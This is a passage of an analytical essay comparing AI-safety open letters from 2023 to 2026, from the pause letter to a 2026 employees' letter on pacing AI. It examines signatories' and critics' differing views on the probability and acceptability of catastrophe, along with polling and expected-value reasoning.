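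| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not zero | Not stated | Not discussed |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Extinction is possible | Scientists must agree it is safe, and the public must approve | Assumes that a ban could hold |
| Employees' letter, 2026 | "A real risk" of losing control | Not stated | Not yet, because the tools don't exist |

### What the 2023 texts claimed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) makes cautious claims about danger. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could agree that AI "can" pose profound risks and that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace us.

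The standard for going ahead is much more demanding. It requires developers to have good reason to be confident, before they build a powerful system, that the results will be good and the risks "manageable", and to be more confident the larger the possible effects. Rudner likewise argued that the strength of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. But "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" specifies how strong the proof must be without saying how small the risk must be. A footnote supports the phrase with an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker demand, because a new car can meet it and still kill someone.

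The letter also says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make decisions such as whether to automate all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation. A person could agree with this claim about who may accept the risk while holding almost any view of how probable it is.

The letter offers little argument that the pause would work. Laboratories and outside experts were supposed to spend it writing shared safety rules, but the letter doesn't explain why six months would be enough. Its evidence that a halt is possible is a footnote listing human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics as precedents. The Institute wanted the pause to be verifiable and to cover every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly.

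By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains only the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could have signed it. Their median forecast of 0.12%, if treated as a chance of extinction, amounts to almost 10 million expected deaths, compared with the about 15 million that the World Health Organization estimates the Covid-19 pandemic caused in its first two years. A person would have to put the risk very close to zero, or think nothing could be done about it, to reject the statement on its merits.

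### Signing one and not the other

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed only the extinction statement. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes Elon Musk as the only leader of an AI company who backed the pause letter, but the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories also includes Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

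The three executives' signatures show that a person can take the risk of extinction seriously without supporting a pause, but not why. An executive might have thought the risk worth running, expected a pause to fail, or not wanted to stop his own company's work. Altman said in April 2023 that he agreed with parts of the pause letter but that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Amodei later said that researchers couldn't have done much with extra time in 2023. Both men were objecting to that particular pause, though either would have found it awkward to say that he accepted the risk.

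Geoffrey Hinton's case shows that a missing signature can be hard to interpret. Of the two 2023 letters, he signed only the extinction statement. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he hadn't signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticise the company while he worked there. He also told Reuters that a pause was unrealistic, although he considered AI an existential risk. In October 2025 he signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

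The wording of a text can also attract sceptics. Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute helped develop in 2017. Under one principle, people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. LeCun could accept that and conclude that very little planning was needed.

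### What signatories wanted

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They wrote to 143 people, mainly the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and their sample contains only signatories willing to talk about their decision.

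Almost none of the signatories had much hope that laboratories would pause for six months, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they wanted regulators and the public to pay attention. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies "some cover" to be cautious.

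They all thought AI development was moving too fast, but they had different dangers in mind:

- false information and political manipulation
- job losses
- the concentration of power in a few companies
- emotional attachment to chatbots
- scams, weapons and other deliberate misuse

Many of these people held positions that didn't depend on the chance of extinction. If Vardi had learned that it was zero, he would still have had his reasons for signing, which were the problems he called "the clear and present danger".

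James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried mainly about existential risk. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if there is even a 1% chance that it would eradicate humankind. As long as he put the risk at 1% or higher, he and someone who put it at 50% would agree about what to do.

Benjamin Rosman's reason falls between probability and acceptability. Engineers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and improve it. Rosman thought people might have "one shot" at getting AI right, which raised the stakes. Someone who agreed with him might want more caution without thinking failure more likely.

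Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire had separate questions on whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. They didn't ask for the probability of catastrophe or the highest risk the person would accept, so although the interviews are good evidence that the signatories had many different reasons, we can't use them to measure how much each reason mattered.

The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in its FAQ that not every signatory fully agreed with the letter. It also reported that someone had maliciously added false names to the list before the letter was ready to publish widely, so a name on an early copy was weak evidence of support.

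### What the critics objected to

Critics of the two 2023 texts had equally varied reasons. The table includes Koppel and Vardi to show that supporters and critics could be concerned about the same kind of question.

| Person | Position | Main issue | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Against the pause | Probability | Pause effectiveness, value of research |
| Andrew Ng | Against the pause | Forgone benefits | Probability, pause effectiveness |
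| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Wanted much more than the pause | Pause effectiveness | A very high probability |
| Authors of *Stochastic Parrots* | Against the letter's focus | Which harms deserve attention | Probability |
| Marc Andreessen | Against slowing AI | Forgone benefits | Probability, competition with China |
| Koppel | Signed the pause letter | Acceptability | |
| Vardi | Signed the pause letter | Which harms deserve attention | |

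Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and LeCun explained in an online discussion in April 2023 why they opposed the pause. LeCun was willing to regulate AI products but saw no point in regulating research. He thought it was too early to discuss how to control human-level AI because nobody had a plausible design for it, and compared this to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. Ng had written that AI was creating great value in education, health care and food, and that people should weigh this value against realistic risks. He thought only governments could stop every team, and that halting a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent.

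When the extinction statement came out, Ng replied that AI would help reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and climate change, so people who wanted humanity to survive should speed up AI. This is close to Aaronson's argument that AI might prevent as many catastrophes as it causes. Ng's claim is about the total risk, so he could share the signatories' horror of extinction and still oppose slowing down.

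Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that he hadn't signed the pause letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like those at the time. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which countries would enforce by bombing an illegal data centre if necessary. But he also said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, so it would be wrong to count him as an opponent of the pause because he didn't sign.

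Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few days after the extinction statement, described developing AI as a moral obligation because it could improve almost everything people do. He also thought the fear that AI would decide to kill people was a category error, because he saw AI as a computer program with no goals of its own. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and compared the resulting deaths to murder. His case also depends on a very low probability of catastrophe, though its moral language makes the dispute look like one about values.

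### Present harms and extinction

The first work cited in the pause letter is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter in a statement published by the DAIR Institute, a research group that Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose what they had built and how, and to hold them responsible for the results.

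Several people who signed the letter had the same worries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about how companies treated the people in poor countries who remove disturbing material from online platforms. Reiner feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most states. Winfield and Gebru could agree about what is wrong with the AI industry but disagree about whether this letter would help.

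The dispute is partly about probability, because the *Stochastic Parrots* authors treat an AI apocalypse as a fantasy. It may also be about values. One person might prioritize identifiable people who are suffering now, while another adds up expected harm wherever it falls. The authors also made the testable claim that talk of an apocalypse distracts people from present harms.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, on whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. It made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater worry. This is good evidence about individual readers. But time and money are much more limited than people's capacity to worry, and the experiments don't show how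 politicians divide their time or how foundations divide their money.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, treated the two concerns as compatible. He named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks and argued that governments and industry should also confront the possibility of extinction. Some measures serve both purposes. The pause letter called for legal liability, outside audits and ways of marking AI-generated material, and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors agreed with some of its recommendations. Requiring companies to reveal their training methods could help both data workers and safety researchers. But budgets are limited, and a person who wants most of the money spent on present harms must either think the extinction risk is low or strongly prefer to help people whom AI is already hurting.

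### Giving the critics other numbers

Andreessen's case is the easiest to put into numbers because he measures the harm of delay in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 31 million in six months. Suppose AI could eventually prevent all these deaths, and a six-month pause would delay that by six months. Suppose he also accepted a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, which is 800 million expected deaths. The pause would then prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it cut that risk by more than about 4%, from 10% to below about 9.6%.

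His opposition to a pause therefore seems to depend on how likely he thinks catastrophe is, unless he also thinks a pause would achieve almost nothing, which he may well. In the same essay he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and wanted American companies to move as fast as they could. If a pause would let China win and China's AI would be more dangerous, a higher probability of catastrophe could make him more opposed to pausing. He doesn't discuss what he would do if he thought the risk was 10%, so the essay doesn't settle whether a higher estimate would change his mind.

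A higher probability of catastrophe might not be enough to persuade LeCun to support a pause. He doubts that language models like GPT-4 will lead to human-level intelligence. If he came to believe there was a 20% chance of catastrophe from a future AI with a different design, stopping laboratories from training larger language models would still do little to prevent it. He would also have to change his mind about which systems are dangerous. Even then, he might object on principle to restricting research, and he didn't say how large a risk would override that objection.

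Yudkowsky already favours the six-month pause, so the test is how easily he might stop supporting it. Under the rule for weighing a pause, with a loss of 100 years of benefit and no downside except the delay, six months is worthwhile at a 95% risk if it removes at least about 0.5% of that risk. At Bengio's 20%, it would have to remove at least 2.5% of the risk. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short to solve the problem, so a lower probability could conceivably turn him against the pause. It could also weaken his case for a ban enforced by air strikes, because he was willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent an outcome he considered almost certain. But he would probably put the loss far above 100 years, in which case neither conclusion follows.

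### What polls of the wording found

The public reacted to the 2023 texts rather like Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults that spring and estimated that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% opposed one. Only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. At least 29% therefore supported a pause without thinking extinction that likely. They may have had other harms in mind, or thought that even a small chance of extinction justified a pause.

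The polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on how it described the proposal. This three-point range was smaller than the gap between the two organisations' results.

In June, Rethink Priorities tested the extinction statement, and 59% of respondents agreed with it while 26% disagreed. It also asked them for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. So the statement was popular among people with very different forecasts, as we would expect, since it doesn't give a probability. It was only slightly more popular than the pause, although, unlike the pause, it didn't commit anyone to anything. Many respondents were probably expressing general unease about AI in both cases.

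### Two conditions for superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". A copy of the statement from July 2026 shows 71,390 signatures. Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

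The two conditions come closer than the other texts to separating the size of the risk from its acceptability. Scientists would judge whether people can control superintelligence, and the public would decide whether it wants the technology. Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted. The ban would therefore stay if scientists agreed that the technology was safe but voters still didn't want to live with machines that outperform them at everything, or if voters were eager for new medicines but scientists disagreed about the danger. In a press release, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent", an objection that applies even if the risk is small.

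The separation isn't complete, because "safely" involves a judgment about acceptable risk. If every scientist agreed that the chance of losing control was one in 1,000, Aaronson, who would accept up to 2%, could call that safe, but Russell, who suggested a limit of one in 100 million a year, could not. They would agree on the probability but still disagree about whether the condition had been met. The separation would be clearer if scientists reported the number and left voters to decide whether it was safe.

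The conditions also put the burden of proof on developers. After eight weeks of argument, the estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration still differed by more than a hundredfold, so a broad consensus could take decades. A supporter may be happy to wait that long, but an opponent who agrees that safety and public approval matter may still see the ban as permanent in practice, especially if scientists can't agree on how superintelligence behaves until somebody has built one.

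*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites the organisers' poll as showing 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. That slightly overstates what people agreed to, because the 64% combines people who wanted proof of safety first with people who wanted no superhuman AI ever, and those who wanted proof of safety might not also want a public veto. The result also doesn't show how many respondents would keep the ban if scientists declared the technology safe.

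### The employees' letter of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI would soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, because companies may be close to automating AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) described these as tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

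By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

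Nearly half of the people who signed the frontier lab employees' open letter worked at Anthropic. According to a count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. The other employees may have disagreed, been nervous about signing, or not heard about the letter in its first day.

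Some of the signatories hold very different views of the risk. Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and Marcus Williams, who reportedly puts it at 70% without regulation or a slowdown, both signed. A copy of the letter's 70 public comments by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows how little the signatories needed to agree on:

| Signatory | Comment | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
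| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but could become so | Probability |
| David Clyde, OpenAI | Afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon | Probability |
| Anonymous, Google | Prefers understanding AI to just building it, even if the risk is very low | Acceptability |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Slowing AI could do more harm than good without proper care | Pause effectiveness |
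| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a pause would put too much power in a few hands | Who controls the pause |

They could agree because they were asking for the option to pause, not for a pause. Suppose Hadfield thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will become dangerous enough to slow down. Suppose also that, if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a catastrophe would forfeit 100 years of AI's benefits. A one-year international pause that removes three-tenths of that risk would save six years of benefits on average and give up one, a net gain of five. If a pause would be useless without new inspection methods and negotiated rules, having them is worth a tenth of that gain, or half a year of AI's benefits. Developing them would surely cost much less. Clyde thinks the danger is more pressing, so they are worth more to him, but both should sign.

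The calculation assumes that governments would use the tools only when they should. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Sawyer signed because he thought a planned slowdown would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Someone who shared Sawyer's worry could still refuse to sign if they expected governments to handle a slowdown badly however well they prepared.

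### Objections to the employees' letter

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had signed the 2023 pause letter, thought the employees had been too timid. He objected to their opening claim that a better future is "not guaranteed" because, by his account, experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He would have preferred the employees to ask for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

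The bridge argument depends on how much risk is acceptable. Soares's estimate of the risk is high, but he would want the bridge closed even at 2%. Drivers can usually take another route, though, whereas someone who is dying may have no other hope of a cure. If Jones's planners expected AI to halve the death rate, they would accept a 20% risk rather than go without AI forever. They could agree with Soares that the risk was that high and still want to go ahead, though they might wait for AI to be made safer first.

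Mowshowitz agreed with many of Soares's criticisms but thought stronger wording would have lost too many signatures. He called the reference to "emerging risks" deliberately ambiguous. One employee could read it as a warning about hacking and another as a warning about human extinction. The ambiguity helped the letter succeed, but it also makes the signatures nearly useless as evidence of what the signatories believe.

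Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks the letter from the opposite direction. Its main objection is that nobody could verify whether China was keeping to an agreement, so the United States would slow down alone. It also asks whether an international committee would tell a man with advanced cancer that his treatment had to wait. If the claim about China is right, a higher probability of catastrophe wouldn't justify the pause, because the pause would remove little or none of the risk. If inspectors could check Chinese data centres, the pause would still delay the man's treatment, and the verdict would depend on how much risk the pause removed and how bad a catastrophe would be. The article estimates neither, so it is unclear whether a higher probability of catastrophe would then change its verdict.

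David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made a different argument in September in response to Amodei's essay about pacing AI. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly on the most capable AI, so they did not need permission or an exemption from competition law. He said that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, he would take it as an attempt to use government against their competitors.

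Sacks didn't offer a probability of his own. He admitted that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories and said he would support them if their unreleased models frightened them enough to slow down. If he accepted Amodei's 25%, he might urge the two companies more strongly to stop, but he would have no obvious reason to change his mind about regulation.

The employees thought no company could slow down alone, while Sacks thought two companies with a growing lead could do it together. If he came to think a rival would catch up within months, his proposal would no longer seem safe to him. He might then support common rules, or he might oppose any slowdown, since he thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. He doesn't say in his post how much risk he would accept to stay ahead of China.
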